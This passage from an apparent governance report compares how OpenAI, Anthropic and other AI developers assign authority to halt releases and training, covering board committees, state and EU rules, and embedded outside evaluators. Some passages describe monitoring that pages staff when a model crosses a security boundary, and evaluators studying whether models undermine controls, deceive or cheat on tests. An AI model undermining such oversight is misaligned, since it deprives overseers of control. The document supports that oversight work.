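Another clause, which may help more, lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This would make it hard for management to overrule the group entirely in secret. Hundreds of colleagues who know about an ignored warning may restrain an executive more than a committee that meets occasionally, but only if employees ask for the summary and feel safe enough to act on it.

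### How much the ban on unsafe releases binds management

The framework's main rule bars OpenAI from releasing a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When the company published version 2, it promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If the rule is strict enough, perhaps it does not matter much who applies it, so Appendix B may seem less important than the rule.

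The framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient, but sends the group's recommendations to Leadership for a final decision. On a strict reading, Leadership may accept only the small risk that remains after the group is satisfied. On a looser reading, Leadership may release the model even if the group considers the safeguards insufficient.

The looser reading seems closer to the text, because Leadership can "approve or reject" recommendations and can act without the group. A chief executive who thinks the group is too cautious can therefore overrule it without breaking the ban, as long as he believes the safeguards are good enough. The ban still gives some protection, since an executive who privately thought a model was too dangerous could not release it and honestly claim to have followed the framework. But it does little to stop one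 who sincerely underestimates the danger, and wanting to launch makes that mistake easier to make.

Management can also lower the standard if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do this, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor did, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The announcement is a useful check because outsiders can dispute it, but the framework does not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree that the company has met the other conditions.

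The people who make decisions under the Preparedness Framework can also change it, through the same process. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

### Whether version 2 is still in force

OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework when it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, saying the older document "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to Appendix B of the older one for details of how the company governs releases.

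The newer framework does add some roles. According to OpenAI, those who can propose changes to it include the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership, which presumably includes Chen. The legal department then oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. This gives people outside research some influence over the framework's text, but not over any particular model.

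OpenAI must present material changes "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish its reasons within 30 days of the update. The section is titled "Update and approval process" but does not state who approves an update. A board that receives a change for oversight could presumably object, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would wait for its answer before making the change.

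The company reviews the newer framework at least every 12 months. If it finds it has departed from its European commitments, it must write a plan to correct this. It also has a plan for how staff detect, escalate and investigate safety incidents. The published summary of that plan refers to "response teams" but does not name an executive who can order a shutdown.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On August 7, 2026, the company determined that its Astra model might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity. On August 18, it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework and that it would revise the document, but it gave no date. By late September, no third version of the framework had appeared.

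Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, using the same definition as version 2. The company released Astra on September 3, the day it published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). So the update that OpenAI expected to make before it had a Critical model seems to have come too late, if it came at all. OpenAI had not promised the update, and it introduced many new safeguards in August. But a reviewer who had counted on having rules for Critical models in advance would have been disappointed.

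### Who can stop research at OpenAI

Appendix B covers release decisions. It sets out what the Safety Advisory Group should do for "each deployment", and the chief executive has the final say on whether to deploy. Other parts of the framework also apply before release. They cover agents that only employees use, if those agents are a substantial advance on earlier ones. If OpenAI forecasts a severe risk from a model, it can also bring that model under the framework partway through development.

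The framework requires more before release for some kinds of danger than for others. A model at the High threshold in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before employees use it on a large scale. For a model at the High threshold in self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls, such as restrictions on who can reach the model's weights. A company could meet this requirement and still let the model do much of the company's research.

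The strongest rule applies to Critical models. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard, and its appendix of example safeguards stops at the High level. A company that followed the rule literally would therefore have had to write new standards before continuing to develop a model like Astra.

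The rule does not identify who orders the halt or who judges whether the new standard is good enough. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it supplied a standard in August and September 2026, when it described stricter isolation, encryption of models and much wider monitoring. But if the usual procedure applied, management decided when those measures were sufficient, while it had a large training run waiting. Development should not resume when the standard exists only on paper, because the framework elsewhere requires sufficient safeguards during the development of Critical models. It would be better to state this in the halt rule itself, which says only that the halt ends when the company has "specified" safeguards.

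The rules that OpenAI introduced after the summer are more specific about who acts. OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI says the teams "are expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anyone who wants to continue therefore has to show that the alarm was a mistake, whereas under Appendix B a worried reviewer has to persuade an executive to hold back a model.

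This is probably the most useful change for a junior reviewer. Someone on duty at night only has to claim that nobody has yet shown the alert to be false, not that the model is dangerous. However, the rule does not spell out what happens if the research team thinks the alert is false and the safety team is unsure. A literal reading suggests the activity should pause, since the doubt remains, but a tired engineer under pressure from a manager may read it differently.

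OpenAI added alignment tests that a new model must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period in which only some staff have access. It called these tests "blocking" and wrote that the monitoring system pages people who can stop work "as appropriate". In describing these safeguards, OpenAI did not identify who sets the pass mark or who may grant an exception, details that often determine whether failing a test keeps a model from being used.

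The September guidelines go furthest, because they include vetoes over training runs. OpenAI called them "initial guidelines" and wrote that it was working on a framework to codify these practices. They give the head of safety a veto over training, but OpenAI's formal Preparedness Framework gives safety reviewers no veto over a release. If the company adds the training veto to the next version of that framework, the head of safety will have more authority than the whole Safety Advisory Group has now.

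### Anthropic

OpenAI's competitors have their own frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists accountability and conditions for halting development among the things such policies share. METR stresses that each policy is different. OpenAI acknowledged that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track.

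Anthropic divides authority differently from OpenAI. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. The officer, who is the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, also approves relevant decisions about both training and release, oversees the resources for safety work, and receives reports from employees who think the company has broken its rules.

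On paper, this officer has far more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The officer is one of the people who decide, so a chief executive who follows the policy cannot simply note the officer's advice and proceed. But the policy does not specify whose decision prevails if the two disagree. It also does not give the officer a fixed term or require the board to approve a dismissal.

Anthropic also does not keep the post of Responsible Scaling Officer separate from research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder with a research background. Kaplan knows enough about the models to challenge the people who train them, and he would be hard to intimidate. But his scientific reputation and wealth grow with Anthropic's success. Some of the objections to Chen's responsibility for both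 research and safety at OpenAI therefore also apply to Kaplan's position.

The policy requires both deciders to share their decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing a model that needs the stronger safeguards. Unlike OpenAI's directors, these directors hear about the decision while they can still prevent the release, although the policy does not require them to approve it.

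Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 as a group of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would gain the power to elect a growing share of the directors and eventually a majority. Trustees serve for one year and choose their successors, so Anthropic's executives do not control who sits on the trust. OpenAI's executives, by contrast, choose every member of the Safety Advisory Group.

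The trust does not vote on releases, so its power over any particular model is indirect. If the trustees thought Anthropic was releasing dangerous models, they could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. That could take months, so the trust is better suited to slow disagreements about the company's direction than to a dispute about a launch due the next day. Anthropic also lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

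In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a third version, which weakened its earlier commitment to stop training if safeguards fell behind. The 2025 text is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic chose to divide authority than of its current obligations. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This procedure is more demanding than OpenAI's, but it did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its commitment.

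### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other companies are vaguer about who decides. The clauses described here date from 2025, and later versions may divide the work differently.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 requires an "appropriate" governance body to approve the safety case before a model that has reached a critical capability becomes generally available. It names the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google as candidates. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most of what people can do.) In spring 2025 the company said Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president for responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

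Google DeepMind's rule is formally stronger than OpenAI's because it requires a council to approve a release, rather than only give advice. But the framework does not specify which council must approve, and a group under a senior scientist might judge a case differently from one under an operating officer. The public text also does not explain how people join these councils, how they vote or whether the head of the laboratory can overrule them. A revision in September 2025 extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, so the rules now also cover some research decisions.

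Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 commits the company to stop developing a model if it would enable a catastrophic outcome and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Internal and outside experts contribute to the assessment, and senior decision-makers review it. The framework does not name these people or exclude research executives. An executive who wants to train the next model could therefore help decide whether the last one was too dangerous to keep developing.

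Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in the same month. Under the framework, senior executives or their delegates make the decision, and Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The company's chief responsible AI officer reviews changes to the framework. Natasha Crampton, who held that post in 2025, came from Microsoft's legal side and did not run model research. Microsoft also places the framework under its ordinary internal audit and board oversight. This is closer to the three lines model than anything in OpenAI's Appendix B, which does not mention auditors.

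xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had the thinnest rules. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers, and described steps it might take in an emergency, such as shutting a system down. It did not set up a reviewing body or identify who makes the final decision on a release. With no named reviewer, most of the five tests have nothing to apply to.

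The table summarises the clauses. "Not stated" means the framework leaves the matter open, though the company may have an unpublished internal rule.

| Company and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | Who appoints the reviewer | Research decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Chief executive or designee | In part; separate guidelines from 2026 cover training runs |
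| Anthropic, May 2025 | Internal teams, with outside advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated; board and trust receive notice before some releases | Not stated | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not stated | An "appropriate" council | Not stated | Not stated | In part |
| Meta, February 2025 | Internal and outside experts | Senior decision-makers | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, for the gravest risks |
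| Microsoft, February 2025 | Not stated | Senior executives or delegates | Not stated; general board oversight | Not stated | Yes, if safeguards are insufficient |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Emergency steps only |

OpenAI looks bad in parts of this table because it wrote more down. It states that management appoints the reviewers and may ignore them. Meta's framework is unclear on both points, which should not count in Meta's favor. Of the six companies, only OpenAI has a framework that expressly lets the board reverse a decision, although most boards could do this anyway by giving the chief executive an order.

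None of the six frameworks protects a reviewer from dismissal by the managers who want to go ahead. Anthropic comes closest to independent authority because its officer shares the decision, but that officer is also a leading scientist at the company. Google DeepMind also comes close because councils must approve, but outsiders cannot check how independent the councils are.

### The gap between rules and practice

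Two companies could adopt Appendix B word for word and behave very differently. The chief executive of one might accept every recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, while the group at the other might get its papers the night before a launch. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the formal authority would be the same at both companies, but the real authority would differ.

A council that must approve each release may approve all of them, so a strong clause does not guarantee a strict review. Practice can also be better than a weak clause requires, since nothing in Appendix B prevents a chief executive from treating the group's advice as binding.

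The rules also apply only after someone decides that they do. OpenAI's framework covers a new release if the model has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases, but only if it hears about them. A team may never ask if it sincerely believes that its update is minor, or if a training run looks routine when it begins.

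To judge how the rules work in practice, outsiders would need to know what reviewers recommended and what management then did. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, but not the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the model's safeguards were sufficient for release, without mentioning the group. The group may have agreed fully, agreed with conditions, or asked for another month. The company already records the group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary. With almost no extra work, it could publish that summary with each model, leaving out the sensitive parts. After a year or two, readers would know how often management goes against its own reviewers.

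## Checks above and outside management: board committees, laws and outside assessors

OpenAI's managers may reject advice from their own Safety Advisory Group but, on paper, not from the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2025, California and Delaware obtained commitments that this committee can stop a release. A safety researcher who cannot get the chief research officer to act on a finding therefore has a better chance with the committee than with anyone in management. Laws and outside assessors help mostly by getting information to people who do not work for the chief research officer.

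### The committee's origins

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, as the company began to train its next major model. OpenAI (2024) listed four directors on the committee: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five employees joined them, including the heads of preparedness and safety systems and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman and people who worked for him thus held six of the nine seats. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, so Altman was helping to judge procedures he was responsible for.

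Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer. Altman was still a member then, according to OpenAI. In September, OpenAI announced a different committee in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), with Kolter as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Altman and the five employees were no longer members. Together with the full board, the committee now had authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

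In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to work together more closely. It was also moving oversight away from management. This combination works only if the overseers learn enough in time to know when to refuse a launch.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which can make money for shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected. California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both allowed the change in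 return for commitments. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General, dated October 27, 2025, contains the fullest version of them.

Under the memorandum, when the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. Company directors normally have much more freedom. A director who voted to release a risky model because the quarter's revenue looked weak would be in breach. However, the same director could argue that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and it would be hard to prove in court that this was not the real reason. The rule also covers only directors and members of the committee, so the chief research officer can still consider the launch date, including when choosing which findings to pass upward.

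The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that every major launch needs the committee's consent, so members who have not finished reading the file can delay a launch by waiting. It could also mean that the committee may only object, so a launch goes ahead unless members act in time. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that tracks whether the company keeps these commitments, OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as "safety and security".

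The committee's power over releases is clearer. Unlike the Safety Advisory Group, it can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the risk thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework would allow the release. It doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule.

The committee's power to stop a training run is much less clear. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", and a power to require safeguards might well extend to how the company trains a model. But the memorandum mentions halting only for releases, and OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on training give the committee access to the safety file but no vote. A research head who wanted to continue a run could reasonably argue that the decision was not the committee's.

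California Attorney General Rob Bonta can sue OpenAI in San Francisco if it breaks the memorandum, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's consent. OpenAI must also notify him before it makes material changes to the committee's authority. These are advantages over a framework that management can amend. But only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties, so a safety researcher who loses their job probably cannot sue under the memorandum.

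### How often the committee has delayed a model

Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. He also said that the company had not pushed back.

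This testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes, is the best evidence that the committee has some real authority. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. A lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the delays caused little disruption. A company might accept a ten-day delay in a quiet month but resist the same delay a day before a competitor's launch. Kolter's word "requested" is also slightly odd for a committee that can require things, though he may only have been polite.

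### What the committee sees, and who works for it

Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the company's directors receive. This stops management from telling the company's board one thing and the nonprofit another, but it does not help much if management informs neither. In 2024, OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases and that the committee would regularly hear from the safety and security teams. Since July 2026 the safety teams have reported to the research side, so even in these conversations the committee may hear from people whose manager would prefer a particular answer.

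The committee could hire people to check what it hears. Its members are part-time directors with other jobs, and a modern safety file can include thousands of transcripts. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff. Ten months later, he signed the critical report as a member of the coalition.

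The committee lacks staff even though the memorandum obliges the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee might still do better to hire its own people, because an employee on loan from the company would eventually return to the department they had been investigating. Even three or four technical staff with access to raw test results would probably make more difference than another formal power.

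The memorandum also doesn't specify who chooses the committee's members. Since it is a committee of the nonprofit's board, the whole board presumably appoints and removes them. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by campaigners critical of the company, counts eleven directors on that board, nine of whom, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Nothing in the memorandum requires the board to keep Kolter as chair, so those nine could outvote the other two and replace him with someone more agreeable, as long as that person was not on the company's board.

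Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that D'Angelo, one of the committee members named in 2024, holds equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. His stake is awkward for someone who must ignore investors' interests when judging whether a model is safe, although delaying a model would seldom endanger such a contract.

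### Paul Christiano's appointment

The agreements gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a year to have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano filled that place on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards. According to the Foundation's more precise announcement, he is a director of the Foundation, a member of the Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

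Observer status is arguably better here than a seat, because Christiano can listen to the company's directors without owing the company a duty. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgments of their answers, so a research head would find it hard to mislead him with reassuring results. The Foundation also described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

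His appointment eases the committee's shortage of expertise much more than its shortage of time. He also works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has agreed to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. He has one vote on the committee and one on the board that appoints it.

### California's SB 53

The agreements with the attorneys general bind only OpenAI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, also applies to other developers and has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how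 the company's internal governance ensures that people follow it.

The law lets the company design that governance. A developer could put its safety team under the head of research, give the head of research the final say on every release, and still comply with SB 53 if it described this honestly. The law does not require an independent safety officer or an outside audit. OpenAI later wrote to California's governor to ask for independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

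SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. If OpenAI's framework required the Safety and Security Committee to approve any dismissal of the head of safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty if the company ignored that rule. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave such promises out. Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI publishes to comply with SB 53, "a watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI says in the newer document only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts.

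Individual reviewers get more protection from the law's whistleblower rules, which cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

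If the head of safety vetoes a training run and explains why in a message to the vice president of research, that message is probably a protected report, provided the feared harm is large enough. A reviewer who objects in writing may therefore be safer than one who raises the same worry in conversation. The protection does not cover reports to journalists or outside researchers, and it does little for someone who objects to a model over harms that are less than catastrophic.

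Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives reviewers a route to directors that the Preparedness Framework lacks, but it is slow, since a company can train and release a model within a quarter. Reports may also go to the wrong board, because OpenAI names a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as the entity that must comply with SB 53, while the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation.

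In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated eleven days after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI tells staff that it expects them to report possible misconduct, including violations of its security rules. Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October exposed the risks of self-policing. SB 53 protects those researchers only if they made the right kind of report to the right people and OpenAI dismissed them for it. OpenAI says it dismissed them for a "breach of trust", which is the kind of reason, independent of any report, that it would have to prove.

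### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to asking for an independent safety officer. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI has signed the Code.

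The Code divides responsibility for severe risks into four roles and describes a way of assigning them that the regulator will presume is good enough. A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk. The other three roles follow the three lines model almost exactly. Research and product executives are the first line, an executive such as a chief risk officer is the second, and someone such as a head of internal audit is the third.

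Under this arrangement, the executive who monitors the risks must not also be responsible for research or product development. Mark Chen could own the risks as chief research officer, but he could not monitor them. Mia Glaese would probably not qualify either, because her job as vice president covers research as well as safety. OpenAI would need someone else, perhaps its general counsel or chief compliance officer, with enough technical staff to do the job.

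A signatory does not strictly have to appoint such a person, because the presumption is a safe harbour. It may divide the responsibilities differently if the result suits its structure and risks. OpenAI's published summary of its European arrangements is hard to judge on this point. OpenAI mentions oversight by the board of its Irish subsidiary and continuing legal and compliance reviews, but does not name an executive outside research who monitors the risks.

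A regulator could reasonably ask OpenAI who fills this role, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to require an answer. It can demand documents and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This gives the Commission the power to stop a release, but only in Europe, and it would usually act after the launch. The Code also commits signatories not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns about severe risks with the authorities.

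### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

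The act does not require an independent safety officer, and it adds no whistleblower protection of its own. Its most interesting addition may be a new office for AI developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department's cybersecurity rules already require the banks it supervises to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board in writing, so its officials would be familiar with the idea of a similar post at an AI company.

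| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Company describes its own arrangement and must follow it | Company assigns four separate roles | Similar to SB 53 |
| Independent safety officer | Not required | Part of the safe harbour, but not compulsory | Not required |
| Protection for staff | Yes, for those who handle catastrophic risks | Signatories promise not to retaliate | None of its own |
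| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is enforceable | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### Embedded assessors

Regulators and directors depend on what the company tells them, so several AI companies have promised to give outsiders direct access. On September 12, 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman promised that OpenAI would host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 do not fulfil that promise. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four assessors, wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

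Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run and read the monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.

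Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will share its findings mainly with those researchers, but will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it does little to check the people who build them.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study, due to start in early December, of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and cheating by its models. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts and some safety case documents, and they can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They have to ask OpenAI for any further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked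 for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each person on the team.

Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo, the assessors also cannot publish information based on what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule makes some sense, since an engineer may misremember a test or repeat a rumour, but it is a serious obstacle to learning who has authority. Logs can show that a model cheated, but if a manager told a reviewer to drop the subject, the reviewer's word may be the only evidence. All four assessors are there to study models, tests and monitoring, not to find out whether managers listen to their safety staff.

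OpenAI also sees the assessors' reports before publication. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control and can tell readers if removals affected its conclusions, but it is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders will therefore learn least about the models involved in research decisions, and they already know less about those decisions than about any others.

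If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report. This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because the committee does not usually get a detailed technical account of OpenAI's safety tests from people whose pay and promotion are independent of the research side.

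None of the published terms lets an assessor delay a release or pause a training run. In September, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. An assessor who finds something alarming can tell OpenAI, and Transluce can also tell the committee, which can halt a release. But Transluce's six weeks run into January, so unless it raises the alarm early, the committee won't have its findings when it decides on any model due out before then.

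## Scores of company frameworks and surveys of experts

The embedded assessors will see transcripts and internal documents at one company. Comparisons between companies rely mostly on published documents, which several groups have scored. The scores show which companies have promised a risk officer, a board committee or an internal auditor, but reveal much less about whether a safety reviewer can stop anything.

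### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria form four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

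Each criterion receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means that the framework does not mention the matter, 25% that it gives a few details, 50% that it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 90% that it treats the matter excellently and in comprehensive detail. A company that scores 90% for its board committee has therefore described the committee very well, but the score does not measure how much power the committee has or how often its view prevails.

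SaferAI also defines a 90% score as meaning that implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature". This is slightly odd, because the raters read only the frameworks and did not check what the companies did. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, OpenAI described its framework as published but still being implemented. About a year earlier, it had issued the version that SaferAI scored.

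All the companies scored low. Anthropic came first overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, G42 (an AI company in the United Arab Emirates) 38% and OpenAI 35%. G42's second place is a little awkward because SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

The table gives the scores most directly related to independent oversight. An "advisory committee" here is a group that advises management on risk decisions.

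| Company | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Advisory committee | All governance criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 23% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% | 25% | 18% |
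| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Magic | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The median scores for an executive risk officer, a board risk committee and internal audit are all 0%. Seven companies, including OpenAI, score 0% on internal audit, and Microsoft has the highest score, at 50%. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. No company reaches 50% on more than one of these three criteria, although the three lines model depends on all three working together.

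### What the high scores reward

Anthropic's 75% score for an executive risk officer looks generous. Under SaferAI's criterion, this executive should make sure risk management works but not own the risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and release, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the job could belong to either the first line or the second. The officer, Jared Kaplan, is also the company's chief science officer. If the raters had applied the criterion strictly, probably none of the twelve companies would have scored well.

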